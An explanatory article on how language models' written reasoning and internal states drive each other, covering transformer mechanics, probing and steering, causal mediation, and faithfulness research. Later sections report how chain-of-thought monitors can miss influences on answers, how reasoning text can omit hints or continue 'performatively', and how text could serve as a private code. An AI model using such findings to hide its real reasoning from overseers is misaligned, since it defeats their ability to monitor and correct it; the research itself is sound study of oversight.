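# How written reasoning and internal representations shape each other in language models

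## How text and internal states produce each other

A large language model is a computer program that continues text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the program processes all the text so far, computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one and appends it to the text. Many models write intermediate text before they answer, either because the prompt includes an instruction such as "let's think step by step" or because their developers trained them to do so. Researchers call this text chain of thought, or written reasoning. It looks like a record of how the model reached its answer, and it is also an input, since each token feeds into the computation of every token that follows. The model computes internal numbers to produce each token, then uses that token in computing the next set of numbers.

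### One step of writing

Almost all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that dates from 2017. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) defines a transformer as a function that maps a sequence of tokens to a probability distribution over the vocabulary.

The model first looks up a vector for each token, a list of several thousand numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, typically dozens. Each layer reads the vector at a position and adds something to it, and researchers call this running total the residual stream. At the first layer, it holds little more than the identity of the current token, according to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models. After the last layer, a fixed matrix called the unembedding converts the vector into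 a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

Each layer combines attention with a small feed-forward network. Attention brings in information from other positions. Each position has a key, which works like a label, and a value, which is the content. Attention compares the current position's query with the earlier keys and mixes the values, giving more weight to those whose keys match. The feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately. Attention doesn't use information from later positions, so later text can't change the vectors at earlier ones. The software can therefore keep the old keys and values in memory, in a cache, instead of recomputing them for each new token.

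The model's internal state is all of its vectors, at every position and layer. An internal representation is a pattern in that state whose content an investigator can identify, such as a leaning towards "yes".

Let $x_1, \dots, x_t$ be the tokens so far, $h_t^{\ell}$ the vector at position $t$ after layer $\ell$, $L$ the number of layers and $U$ the unembedding matrix. The loop is then

$$h_t^{\ell} = F_\ell(x_1, \dots, x_t), \qquad x_{t+1} \sim \mathrm{softmax}(U h_t^{L}).$$

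The state at position $t$ is a function of all the tokens up to $t$. The model uses the top-layer vector to compute probabilities for the next token, samples one, and adds it to the input for position $t+1$. In *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) write this loop as $S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus M(S_k)$, where $S_k$ is the text after $k$ steps, $M$ is the whole model and $\oplus$ means "append". They compare the model to a person at a whiteboard whose memory resets every ten seconds and who may add one word to the board between resets. The person has to work out again anything they did not write down.

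### The two routes from past to future

The whiteboard picture leaves out the cache, which does keep earlier results within reach. Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026), in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*, set out both routes in symbols, with $i$ for an earlier position, $j$ for a later one and $p_i$ for the probabilities at position $i$:

$$\text{attention: } h_i^{\ell} \to h_j^{\ell+1} \qquad\qquad \text{token: } h_i^{L} \to p_i \to x_{i+1} \to h_{i+1}^{0}$$

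Attention moves information up by a layer and never down. *Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) defines the set of earlier states within reach of layer $\ell$ at position $t$ as $\{(t', \ell') : t' < t,\ \ell' < \ell\}$ and calls the cached results "depth-frozen". If a result first appears at layer 50 of a 60-layer model, layers 51 to 60 can read it at every later position, but layers 1 to 50 cannot unless the model writes it down. The result then enters the bottom layer as a token, and all 60 layers can work on it.

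The restriction exists so that training can process all positions of a text at once, which is possible because no layer needs anything from the layers above it. Wang and colleagues point out that the restriction has no benefit when the model writes, since it produces tokens one at a time anyway.

To name the capital of the country where a certain novelist was born, a model has to identify the country before it can find the capital. If it identifies the country in too late a layer, too few layers remain to find the capital. Tirosh and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Eden Biran and colleagues in which copying the late result back into an earlier layer corrected up to 66% of failures on such two-step questions.

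### A sum, done silently and in writing

Arithmetic makes the difference between the routes easy to see. In the study of the Claude models, Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49, without writing any intermediate text. The study tracked the intermediate values across layers with the J-lens, which reads out the tokens that a state disposes the model to say. On a scale from 0 at the bottom layer to 100 at the top, none of the values shows in roughly the first third. Then 21 reaches first rank near 71, 42 follows about eight points higher, and 49 appears only in the final layers. Experiments that replaced parts of the state confirmed that these are the depths at which the values matter for the answer.

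So the model does the operations in the right order, each in later layers than the one before. It computes 21 internally, and the number never appears in the text. Each operation uses up layers, and once the model has computed 21, less than a third of them remain for the doubling and the addition. A sum with several more operations would probably not fit, though the limit is not a fixed number of operations, because a model can start some of the work at earlier positions.

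If the model writes out its intermediate results, it first computes 4 + 17 and writes 21. That token is the input at the next position, so the doubling can start at the first layer and use all the layers. After the model writes 42, the remaining addition can use all the layers too. Each of the three forward passes then handles one step, instead of a single pass handling all three. This assumes that each number is a single token and ignores the words and signs in between.

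The written number also has its own effect on what follows. If the model had written 31 by mistake, later positions would have had access to both the 31 and the original question, and the answer could have followed either. In *Opening the Black Box*, a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) describe parts of the attention mechanism that specialise in reading written results. In a counting task, one of these "iteration heads" attends to the written "Step 4" as the model produces "Step 5".

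### Writing as extra depth

A transformer with a fixed number of layers performs a fixed number of successive operations per token. According to results summarised by Pan and colleagues, this confines it to TC⁰, a class of problems that very shallow circuits can solve. Under standard conjectures, that class excludes problems in which the number of unavoidable successive steps grows with the size of the input. Feeding the output back in lifts this limit because the effective depth then grows with the length of the text. A transformer that writes enough steps can solve any problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

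Tirosh and colleagues tested the role of feedback by training two-layer transformers to follow a sequence of rearrangements of five objects and report the final order. An ordinary network that had to answer in one pass solved sequences of up to 6 rearrangements but was at chance from 12 on, even with eight times the training. A recurrent network of the same depth, which passed its output distribution on to the next position, solved every length up to 16, the longest in training. A third network, which learned from the recurrent network's states, reached 96% at 32 rearrangements and 65% at 64. These networks used no words, but written reasoning supplies the same kind of feedback in a narrower form, one token per step.

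How much can a model do between one written token and the next? Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, count the longest chain of elementary operations that does not pass through something a person can read, and treat tokens as readable. Their upper bounds for Google's Gemma 3 models run from 4,490 operations for the smallest to 11,662 for the largest. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, use a slightly different count and give an approximation for a standard transformer,

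$$L \cdot \left(4\lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 S \rceil + 17\right),$$

with $d$ for the length of the vectors and $S$ for the length of the text. With 60 layers, vectors of 5,000 numbers and a text of 100,000 tokens this comes to 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160. The length of the text hardly matters: going from a thousand tokens to a million adds about 13%. A model may write for hours, and its longest chain of unwritten successive operations is still the depth of one pass. This measures what the design permits. It does not show that the text is informative, and Sheffield and colleagues deliberately count tokens as readable even when training has made the reasoning garbled.

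Meaningless tokens can also help: Pan and colleagues report experiments in which models solved hard problems after writing only dots. The dots give the model more positions at which to compute in parallel, each with the same number of layers. Pan and colleagues interpret the result as extra depth, which seems too generous. Extra depth requires a token whose choice depends on what the model has just computed, and a dot carries no result down to the bottom layers.

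All of this holds for the standard design, which several groups are now changing. Wang and colleagues feed the top vector back into the bottom layer together with the token. Tirosh and colleagues feed back the probabilities of the leading candidates, and *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026) feeds back the outputs of individual layers. Each of these changes adds a third route, which carries information from higher layers to lower ones without words. Sheffield and colleagues calculate that a model reasoning through such feedback has an unwritten depth equal to the depth of one pass multiplied by the number of steps. Developers of closed models rarely disclose their designs, though OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the computational depth of the company's present frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". The claim that a closed model has only two routes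 is therefore an assumption.

### How much a token carries

A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most $\log_2 100{,}000 \approx 16.6$ bits. A residual vector of 5,000 sixteen-bit numbers takes 80,000 bits to store, about 4,800 times as much. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) puts the ratio at about 2,700 for a vector of 2,560 numbers. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025) calculates that a vector of 2,048 sixteen-bit numbers could, in theory, hold roughly 1,931 tokens of text.

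These ratios are easy to over-interpret because 80,000 bits is the vector's storage size. The vector is a function of the tokens, so after ten tokens it can take at most $100{,}000^{10}$ different values, or 166 bits' worth, regardless of its length. The 16.6 bits per token is also a ceiling, reached only if all tokens are equally likely. If the model always picks the most probable token, that token adds no information in the information-theoretic sense, since anyone with the model and the earlier text could have computed it. Writing 21 still helped because it made finished work available to earlier layers that could not otherwise have reached it, though each token can carry only a little of that work.

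### The same text recreates the same state

The formula for $h_t^{\ell}$ takes only tokens as inputs, so with fixed weights, the same tokens produce the same internal state. Levy and colleagues conclude that the cache contains nothing the model could not recompute from the text. If the cache were deleted halfway through and the model reread its own text, the computation would continue as before. Chance enters only when the model samples a token, and the sampled token appears in the text. The state can therefore hold results that the model has computed without writing them, such as the 21, but it holds no memory independent of the text. If a model has "thought of a number" without writing it, the number is in the state only because the text so far produces it, and the same text would produce it again.

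Text can also be recovered from the internal states it produces. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that different texts almost surely give different vectors at the last position. Two texts can give the same vector only if the model's weights belong to a set of measure zero, which ordinary training does not reach. The researchers made billions of comparisons across six models and found no such collision. Their algorithm also rebuilt exact texts from the vectors at a single layer, by trying candidate tokens at each position until one produced the matching vector. The proof does not cover models with coarsely rounded weights, and it does not guarantee a minimum size for the difference between vectors. Since editing even one word of the reasoning will almost surely change the state, experimenters cannot treat a change in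 the state alone as evidence that the word mattered.

In practice, "the same state" means the same up to rounding. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, ran identical prompts while varying the batch size, the number of requests the hardware handles together. In two of the three models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, at least 99.9% of the vectors at the end of the prompt were bit-for-bit identical with 32-bit numbers. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, these models' vectors differed by about 1%. The order in which the hardware adds rounded numbers affects the sum. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) stresses that this order can depend on which other requests share the server. Fixing the random seed does not remove the effect.

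Differences of this size have little effect until they change which of two closely matched tokens the model picks. In Khatri's bfloat16 runs, changing the batch size altered the first generated token in 2.1% of cases, and by the twentieth token, 25% of the paired runs had different tokens. Simple classifiers applied at the generated positions changed their output in 0.12 to 0.15% of cases where the tokens matched and in 12.9% where they had diverged. Rounding has most of its effect by changing the text, which is a good reason to compare internal states only over identical tokens.

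### The basic tools

An investigator can also break the rule on purpose by altering the internal state in the middle of a run, or can alter the text and let the state change as a result. Most of these interventions use one of five techniques.

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read one piece of information from a model's internal state, such as the answer the model is about to give. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in that state, but the model may not use it.

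Steering adds a chosen vector $v$ to the model's internal state $h$ while the model runs, $h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The vector usually comes from the difference between the model's states under two contrasting conditions (*Negative Before Positive*, 2026).

Patching replaces part of a model's internal state in one run with the corresponding part from a run on a different input. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) defines the effect as the change in some measure of the output, $\Delta L = L(\text{patched}) - L(\text{unpatched})$. A large change indicates that the output depends on the replaced part.

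Forced text, or prefill, is text that the experimenter places in the model's own turn for the model to continue. It changes the words directly and the internal state only as a result, and it can put the model in a position it would rarely reach through its own writing.

Resampling keeps the reasoning up to a chosen point and has the model generate the rest many times to see how the outcomes vary. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) prefer it to artificial edits because the model itself writes every continuation. In decision-making tasks, they found that artificial edits had small and unstable effects compared with resampling.

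## Stating the question so that an experiment can answer it

A language model computes tokens from internal states and internal states from tokens, so its written reasoning and its internal state always drive each other. This is true whether the model is solving a hard problem step by step or writing nonsense, so the loose question of which drives the other has a trivial answer. For an experiment to answer it, the question has to specify some content in the state, some words, and which effect of one on the other would count.

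### What counts as driving

A representation drives the text if identifiable content, such as a leaning towards "yes", is present in the model's internal state before the model writes the words in question, and changing that content changes the words. Both conditions are needed because a probe can find a leaning that the model never uses, and an alteration can change the text merely by damaging the computation.

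Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested the two conditions separately. They trained probes on the models' internal state at the colon of "Let's think step by step:", before any reasoning, and then steered the models along the directions the probes found. Steering can also change answers by damaging the model, which could be mistaken for evidence that the probe's direction drives the answer. As a control, they therefore steered with vectors of the same length in random directions at right angles to the probe's. Random steering changed answers at rates that levelled off near 50%, which is what a badly damaged model would produce by guessing between two options. Steering along the probe's direction changed more answers.

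The text drives a representation if the meaning of the words, and not just their number or position, changes content that the model later uses. This is harder to show because any edit to the text almost surely changes the state, and any extra token gives the model another position at which to compute. Pan and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Aryasomayajula Ram Bharadwaj in which the deeper layers still encoded the written steps after placeholders replaced them. A model can therefore do better when it writes more, and even work through the expected steps, without using the meaning of the written tokens.

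Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, distinguishes the meaning of the text, the path of the hidden states and the amount of sequential computation. Asking a model to reason step by step changes all three at once, so a gain in accuracy doesn't show which of them mattered. A strong case that the text's meaning matters would need an experiment that changes the meaning while keeping the amount of computation the same. Wang thinks current evidence supports treating hidden states as the default object of study, but concedes that many of the supporting experiments didn't keep the amount of computation the same either.

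*Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) lists suitable comparisons for a single question: a direct answer, the model's own reasoning, a correct text that the experimenter inserts, the same text with a minimal error, and an irrelevant text of equal length. If the irrelevant text helps as much as the correct one, the benefit doesn't come from the text's meaning. If the minimal error shifts the answer in the direction it implies, the text's meaning is affecting the answer.

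Many studies measure only the effect on the final answer. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025), for example, adds small random offsets to the numbers in a reasoning step and classifies the step as "decorative" if this has little effect on the model's answer. This method can miss a step's influence on what the model writes next. In *Schrödinger's CoT* (2026), Kang, Musker and colleagues had OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B add three-digit numbers, changed a digit in its written steps and let it continue. The model explicitly corrected the error in 73% of the 60 continuations they labelled by hand. The wrong digit caused the model to write the correction, even though the final answer stayed the same.

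### Unrolling the loop in time

The dependence looks circular only as long as "state" and "text" have no dates. Let $h_0$ be the state at the end of the prompt, $x_1, x_2, \dots, x_n$ the tokens of the reasoning, $h_k$ the state at the position of token $x_k$, and $y$ the answer. Then

$$h_0 \to x_1 \to h_1 \to x_2 \to h_2 \to \cdots \to x_n \to h_n \to y,$$

and the cache adds arrows that skip the words:

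$$h_i \to h_j \quad \text{for all } i < j.$$

Every arrow in the graph points from something earlier to something later, so the graph has no cycles and the usual methods for measuring causes apply. Whether the state at the end of the prompt influences the next fifty words and whether those words influence the state after them are separate questions, and the answers can both be yes.

Researchers often use coarser graphs. *Making Reasoning Matter* (2024) includes only the problem, the reasoning and the answer, and treats the reasoning as a mediator, which passes on part of the problem's effect on the answer. *Correlation or Causation* (2025) adds a variable for the long "thinking" that some models write before a tidier explanation, and classifies reasoning by which arrows are found through intervention. These graphs are easier to test, but they leave out the internal state, which must carry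 any influence that bypasses the text.

The unrolled graph also shows why observation isn't enough to separate the influence of the internal state from that of the written reasoning. Two runs with the same prompt and the same reasoning have the same state, so comparing them can't show what the state contributes. An experimenter has to keep the reasoning the same and alter either the state directly or the prompt.

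### Direct and text-mediated effects

Suppose an investigator can make a model lean towards "yes" or "no" before it starts to reason, for instance by steering. Let $T(s)$ be the text that the model writes from leaning $s$, and let $P(s, t)$ be the chance that it finally answers "yes" with leaning $s$ and text $t$, averaged over many sampled texts. The total effect compares two runs in which each leaning comes with its own text:

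$$\text{TE} = P(\text{yes}, T(\text{yes})) - P(\text{no}, T(\text{no})).$$

The direct effect changes the leaning and keeps the text that the no-leaning model wrote:

$$\text{DE} = P(\text{yes}, T(\text{no})) - P(\text{no}, T(\text{no})).$$

The text-mediated effect keeps the leaning and swaps the text:

$$\text{ME} = P(\text{no}, T(\text{yes})) - P(\text{no}, T(\text{no})).$$

The definitions come from *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001), under the names natural direct effect and natural indirect effect. In one of the paper's examples, a drug causes headaches, and patients treat them with aspirin, which may itself affect the disease. The drug's natural direct effect is the change it would cause if each patient took only as much aspirin as they would have taken without the drug. Pearl noted that measuring this normally requires testing the same patients both with and without treatment,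 which is rarely feasible. An investigator can easily do this with a language model by running the same prompt as often as needed and inserting the text from another run.

The numbers in this table are invented. Each is a chance of answering "yes".

| | Text from the yes-run | Text from the no-run |
|---|---|---|
| **Yes-leaning state** | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| **No-leaning state** | 0.70 | 0.10 |

Changing both the state and the text has a total effect of 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80, in either order. Changing the state first raises the chance from 0.10 to 0.35, a direct effect of 0.25, and then changing the text adds 0.55. Changing the text first raises the chance from 0.10 to 0.70, a text-mediated effect of 0.60, and then changing the state adds 0.20.

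They differ because the effect of the leaning depends on the text it comes with. The leaning adds 25 percentage points with a text that supports "no" and 20 with a text that supports "yes". The formulas for DE and ME both start from the bottom-right cell, so they give 0.25 and 0.60, which add up to 0.85, more than the total of 0.80. The two routes overlap a little, and the sum counts the overlap twice. Pearl showed that the total effect equals the text-mediated effect of going from "no" to "yes" minus the direct effect of going back, here 0.60 − (−0.20). The direct and mediated effects are guaranteed to add up to the total only in linear systems, and a transformer isn't linear. The leaning also has a larger effect with the no-run's text (1.58) than with the yes-run's (1.35) when measured in log-odds, which have no ceiling, so the gap isn't just a result of probabilities stopping at 1.

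The order hardly matters in this example, but in other cases it can decide the whole result. Suppose either route is enough on its own, so three cells hold 0.90 and the last holds 0.10. Changing the state first then assigns all 0.80 to the direct effect, and changing the text first assigns all 0.80 to the text. Such redundancy is quite plausible. Pan and colleagues describe work by Subhabrata Dutta and colleagues in which a model tried to solve the problem directly from the question while also following the written steps, and the two lines of computation converged in later layers. If a study reports one split without the four cells, the split is hard to interpret.

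Reading a model's written reasoning gives only weak evidence about how the model reached its answer. When Cox and colleagues steered models into giving a wrong answer, some wrote false premises that supported it, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Others wrote true premises and drew a conclusion that didn't follow, so steering must have changed their answer by some route other than the stated argument. The false premises are ambiguous, because the model may have needed them to reach the answer or may have written them to fit an answer that was already fixed. We can tell these apart only by giving the same text to an unsteered model and checking its answer.

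### Three hypotheses and what they predict

The answer-first hypothesis is that the model settles on an answer before it starts reasoning, or soon after, and the text justifies that answer. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) call this post-hoc reasoning, meaning reasoning that the model produces after its conclusion is guaranteed. The text-builds hypothesis is that the model's internal state doesn't contain the answer until the written steps have produced it, as when a sum is too long to do in one pass. The mutual hypothesis is that the model starts out leaning toward an answer, the text strengthens or corrects that leaning, and the updated leaning shapes the next words.

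| Experiment | Answer first | Text builds the answer | Each corrects or reinforces the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe the state before the reasoning | Final answer readable almost at once | Near chance, rising as the steps appear | Partly readable; the reading may later reverse |
| Steer the state before the reasoning | Answer changes, even with the old text forced in | Answer changes only if the written steps change | Answer and text both change; the effect grows or fades along the text |
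| Replace the reasoning with filler of equal length | Answer stays | Accuracy falls to the level without reasoning | Answer changes mainly where the leaning was weak |
| Plant an error in one step | Answer stays; later text works around the error | Answer follows the error | Some errors carry through, others prompt a correction |
| Combine one run's state with another's text | Mostly direct effect | Mostly text-mediated effect | Both; the split depends on the order |
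| Resample from successive points | Same answer from the start | Answers vary until a decisive step | Answers drift towards or away from the first leaning |
| Train only the text or only the state | The other side barely moves | Training the text also changes the answers | Changes spread in both directions |

No single row is decisive. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task, which seems to fit the answer-first hypothesis. But when they replaced it with reasoning that contained a misleading mistake, more than half of the answers on one task, spotting anachronisms, changed in every model, although the models had scarcely needed the reasoning for that task. Removing the reasoning tests whether a model has an answer without it, while replacing it tests whether misleading reasoning can override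 that answer. Both were true on the anachronism task, which fits the mutual hypothesis better than either of the others.

The hypotheses apply to a particular question, or even a particular step, not to a model as a whole. Lanham and colleagues found that models relied heavily on the text for some tasks and not at all for others. Kang and colleagues found similar variation within a single type of sum. On average, the model's next output followed the altered number in 39% of cases. At the last step, where the model only had to copy the total, it copied the altered total about half the time and gave the original one otherwise.

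The row on planted errors has a further problem, because the edit may change the process it is meant to measure. When Kang and colleagues altered one of the additions in the model's middle layers (5 to 19) instead of in the text, the model mostly followed the altered number. When they altered it at earlier or later layers, the model mostly kept its original result. They suggest that the early layers check the text for errors and that the model then relies less on a step that looks wrong. If so, planted errors make the text look less important than it is in an ordinary run. The explanation is attractive, but the evidence comes from three-digit addition, where a wrong digit is unusually easy to spot.

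### Reasoning text as stored state

Levy and colleagues go further and treat reasoning text as stored working state, rejecting the idea that it describes reasoning at all. In their framework, State over Tokens, the text holds what the model needs for the next step, but it needn't record how the model carried out the last one.

Their main example is a program that computes each Catalan number (1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42) from all the earlier ones and appends the result to its own input. The program needs 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 to compute 42, but that list doesn't explain the calculation, because it leaves out the multiplications and additions. A variant could compute two numbers at a time and write down only the second, so even the list of results may have gaps. Another variant could add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 from every number it reads. It would work just as well, but its output would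 be 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, and a person who took those numbers at face value would misunderstand all of them.

The view explains how a model can depend on a text that is useless as an explanation. It also fits experiments cited by Levy and colleagues, in which models trained to write irrelevant reasoning still gave accurate answers.

The add-10 program shows only that a private code is possible. Levy and colleagues give the main reason to doubt that models use one. Training on enormous amounts of human writing may lead models to use words in their ordinary sense, and an elaborate code would take extra computation. The question can also be tested. When Kang and colleagues changed 511 to 611 in a written sum, they counted the output as following the edit if it was 641, the ordinary sum of 611 and 30. The model often gave that answer, which there would be no reason to expect if it used the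 digits as a private code.

Text that stores state can also be an explanation. If a model writes 21 and then 42, and changing the 21 changes the 42 in the expected way, a reader has learned something true about the process, even without seeing how the model doubles a number. Levy and colleagues leave open whether the same tokens can serve both purposes well. They see a tension because the most useful state may be redundant or unreadable. Their starting claim that reasoning text is not a faithful explanation is stronger than their evidence, which consists of cases where the text left something out or didn't matter.

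Their claim that only the text carries information from one step to the next also fails under steering, when the state contains something that the text alone would not reproduce. This makes it possible to measure a direct effect.

### Driving is not faithfulness

A text drives a model's answer if changing the text changes the answer, and it is faithful if it correctly describes how the model reached the answer. A text can be faithful without driving the answer. If Claude Opus 4.5 wrote out the steps of a sum it had already done internally, the description would be accurate, but deleting it might not change the answer.

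In *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* (2024), nostalgebraist argues that most tests of faithfulness check whether the answer uses any information besides what is in the text. This is easier to answer than whether the text describes the process, and a model can fail the test for good reasons. Cox and colleagues point out that a model that already knows the answer and finds a mistake in its reasoning can either ignore the mistake or follow it to a wrong answer. Users probably want the model to ignore it, but the tests count that as unfaithful.

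Other tests put a hint in the prompt, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and check whether the reasoning mentions it. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, found that the reasoning of three small models omitted the hint in at least 80% of the cases where it had changed the answer. They argue that many of these texts are incomplete rather than false, and they estimate that part of the hint's effect was indirect, passing through the text even when it never mentioned the professor. When they sampled 16 texts per question from one of the models, Gemma 3 4B, at least one text mentioned the professor in close to 90% of cases.

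That last figure may be too high, because another language model judged whether each text mentioned the hint, and its precision was only 36%. Even a judge that wrongly reported a mention in 5% of texts would report at least one false mention in 56% of sets of 16 texts. But the same procedure produced almost no increase for two less conspicuous kinds of hint, so the judge's errors probably don't explain the whole increase.

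The clearest evidence that a text can drive an answer and still leave out what shaped it comes from Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*. They counted the reasoning as necessary if the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the answer without it, which rules out an answer that was ready in advance. To measure the influence of one fact about a patient, they compared how often the model gave the correct diagnosis with the fact ($p_1$) and without it ($p_0$). The share of correct answers that owe something to the fact is then at least

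$$R = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}.$$

On a difficult diagnosis task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers for which the written reasoning was necessary, and one clinical attribute influenced at least 24%. The reasoning almost never mentioned either influence. Bürger and colleagues note that the reasoning can be necessary for one part of a problem, such as converting laboratory values, while another fact affects the answer in a single pass or slightly biases many steps. They expect the reasoning to be a reliable guide to an influence that takes many consecutive steps to work out, but they haven't tested this.

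## Measuring when an answer forms inside the model and when the text reveals it

If the answer-first hypothesis is right, the answer should be readable from the model's internal state long before a reader could find it in the text, whereas under the text-builds hypothesis it should appear in both at about the same time. Researchers can measure when it appears in each without altering anything inside the model. Timing alone can't show what causes what, but it narrows down where an intervention is worth trying.

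### The procedure

1. Let the model reason and answer as usual. Split the reasoning into steps, such as sentences or paragraphs, and save the internal state at every token.
2. Train a probe to predict the model's eventual answer from the states up to a given point, and test it on new questions.
3. Cut the reasoning at the same points and make the model answer at once. This is forced answering: the experimenter closes the reasoning, writes the beginning of an answer and compares the probabilities the model gives to each option.
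4. Show another language model, the monitor, the text up to each point and have it judge whether the text has given the answer away.
5. Plot the accuracy of the probe, the forced answers and the monitor against the position in the text.

All three should predict the model's final answer, whether or not it is correct. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead tracked the probability of the correct answer. On that measure, a model that settles early on a wrong answer looks undecided.

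For yes/no questions, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, worked out exact definitions that need no probe. At each token $t$ they compute the log-odds of the two answers from the model's own probabilities,

$$\delta_t = \log P_t(\text{yes}) - \log P_t(\text{no}).$$

The onset is the first token at which a simple program can read the answer off the text. The commitment time is the earliest token at which $\delta_t$ favours the eventual answer by at least 2, or about 88% confidence, and after which the preference doesn't flip before the onset. The lead is the difference:

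$$\text{lead} = t_{\text{onset}} - t_{\text{commit}}.$$

Researchers asked a small model, Qwen3-4B, whether the sum of four numbers was even and had it give its verdict at the end of a five-line response. The verdict appeared at token 43 on average. The model had settled on it 17 tokens earlier, by about token 26, which was well after it started writing.

Cutting the text and letting the model continue reasoning can't replace forced answering here. A model that always picks the most probable token will write the same continuation from every cut and reach the same answer, so the test would make it seem to have decided at the very start. Zhang and colleagues call this test tautological.

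### Easy recall and hard science questions

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, ICML 2026) compared all three curves in two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 with 671 billion parameters and OpenAI's GPT-OSS with 120 billion. The four-option questions came from a corrected version of MMLU, a broad exam that mainly tests recall, and from GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics.

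An ordinary linear probe, which reads the vector at a single token, did little better than chance on DeepSeek-R1's MMLU responses, averaging 31.9% accuracy over all positions when chance was about 28%. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token so far and pools the vectors accordingly, reached 88.0%. This probe was trained on MMLU responses cut at random points. Applied unchanged to GPQA-Diamond, it averaged 67.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and 50.7% for GPT-OSS. The monitor was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, instructed not to solve the question itself and to reply "N/A" unless the text leaned towards an option.

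On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start of the reasoning, and the monitor reached similar accuracy only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started with much lower accuracy and improved together. Boppana and colleagues summarise this contrast with a "performativity rate", the difference in how steeply accuracy rises over the text between the probe (or forced answering) and the monitor. A rate near zero means that both improved about equally as the text continued.

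| | Probe and monitor | Forced answer and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek-R1, MMLU** | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| **DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond** | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| **GPT-OSS, MMLU** | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| **GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond** | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The contrast is large for DeepSeek-R1 and much weaker for GPT-OSS, whose rate on the hard questions is about half its rate on the easy ones. The rate compares slopes, so a probe that stayed 20 points ahead of the monitor throughout would score zero. The probe and the forced answers did stay somewhat ahead of the monitor on GPQA-Diamond, so the rate of 0.012 doesn't mean that the text revealed the answer as soon as the model's internal state contained it.

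One of the MMLU questions asked what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe's confidence in DeepSeek-R1's eventual answer was over 90% as soon as the prompt ended. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence didn't change. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative, which suggests a show put on for someone, but the measurement supports only the narrower claim that the text didn't commit to an answer that was already available. Someone who knew the term could have guessed the answer immediately, but the monitor wasn't allowed to use its own knowledge.

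They also tested stopping DeepSeek-R1 early, once the probe was confident of the answer. On MMLU, stopping at 95% confidence kept 97% of the model's accuracy and saved 68% of the tokens. On GPQA-Diamond, stopping at 80% confidence also kept 97% of the accuracy and saved half the tokens. So even on GPQA-Diamond, where the reasoning looked genuine, a good part of it came after the probe could read the answer.

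The same questions can be easy for one model and hard for another. Boppana and colleagues repeated the MMLU analysis on smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The best probe's accuracy, averaged over the reasoning text, rose from 55% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model to 73% for the 32-billion-parameter model, compared with 88% for DeepSeek-R1 itself. In the smallest model, the probe started near chance and improved mainly in the second half of the reasoning.

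### What happens when the model backtracks

Reasoning models often write things like "wait, that's wrong". If such phrases were only a habit of style, they should be just as common when the answer was never in doubt. To test this, Boppana and colleagues used the monitor to mark every step that contained a self-correction, a sudden realisation or doubt about earlier reasoning. They then selected the 215 of DeepSeek-R1's 522 MMLU runs in which the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or higher throughout.

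The confident runs had 0.020 such turning points per step, and the others had 0.045. For GPT-OSS the figures were 0.053 and 0.096. Turning points are therefore related to real uncertainty, but they were still about half as common in the confident runs as in the others. The paper's abstract overstates the relationship by saying that they occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's reading. Some of the doubt that the models wrote down did not show up in the probe's reading.

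Boppana and colleagues concluded that there was no consistent order in which the model's internal state and its text change. They looked for turning points in the text within ten steps of a 20% change in the probability of the probe's leading answer. On MMLU, DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered about twice as often after such a change as in stretches without one, while turning points did little to predict later changes in the probe. This would suggest that the internal state changes first, but the pattern disappeared on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, turning points seemed to come before the probe changes in some analyses, and the results depended heavily on the window and threshold.

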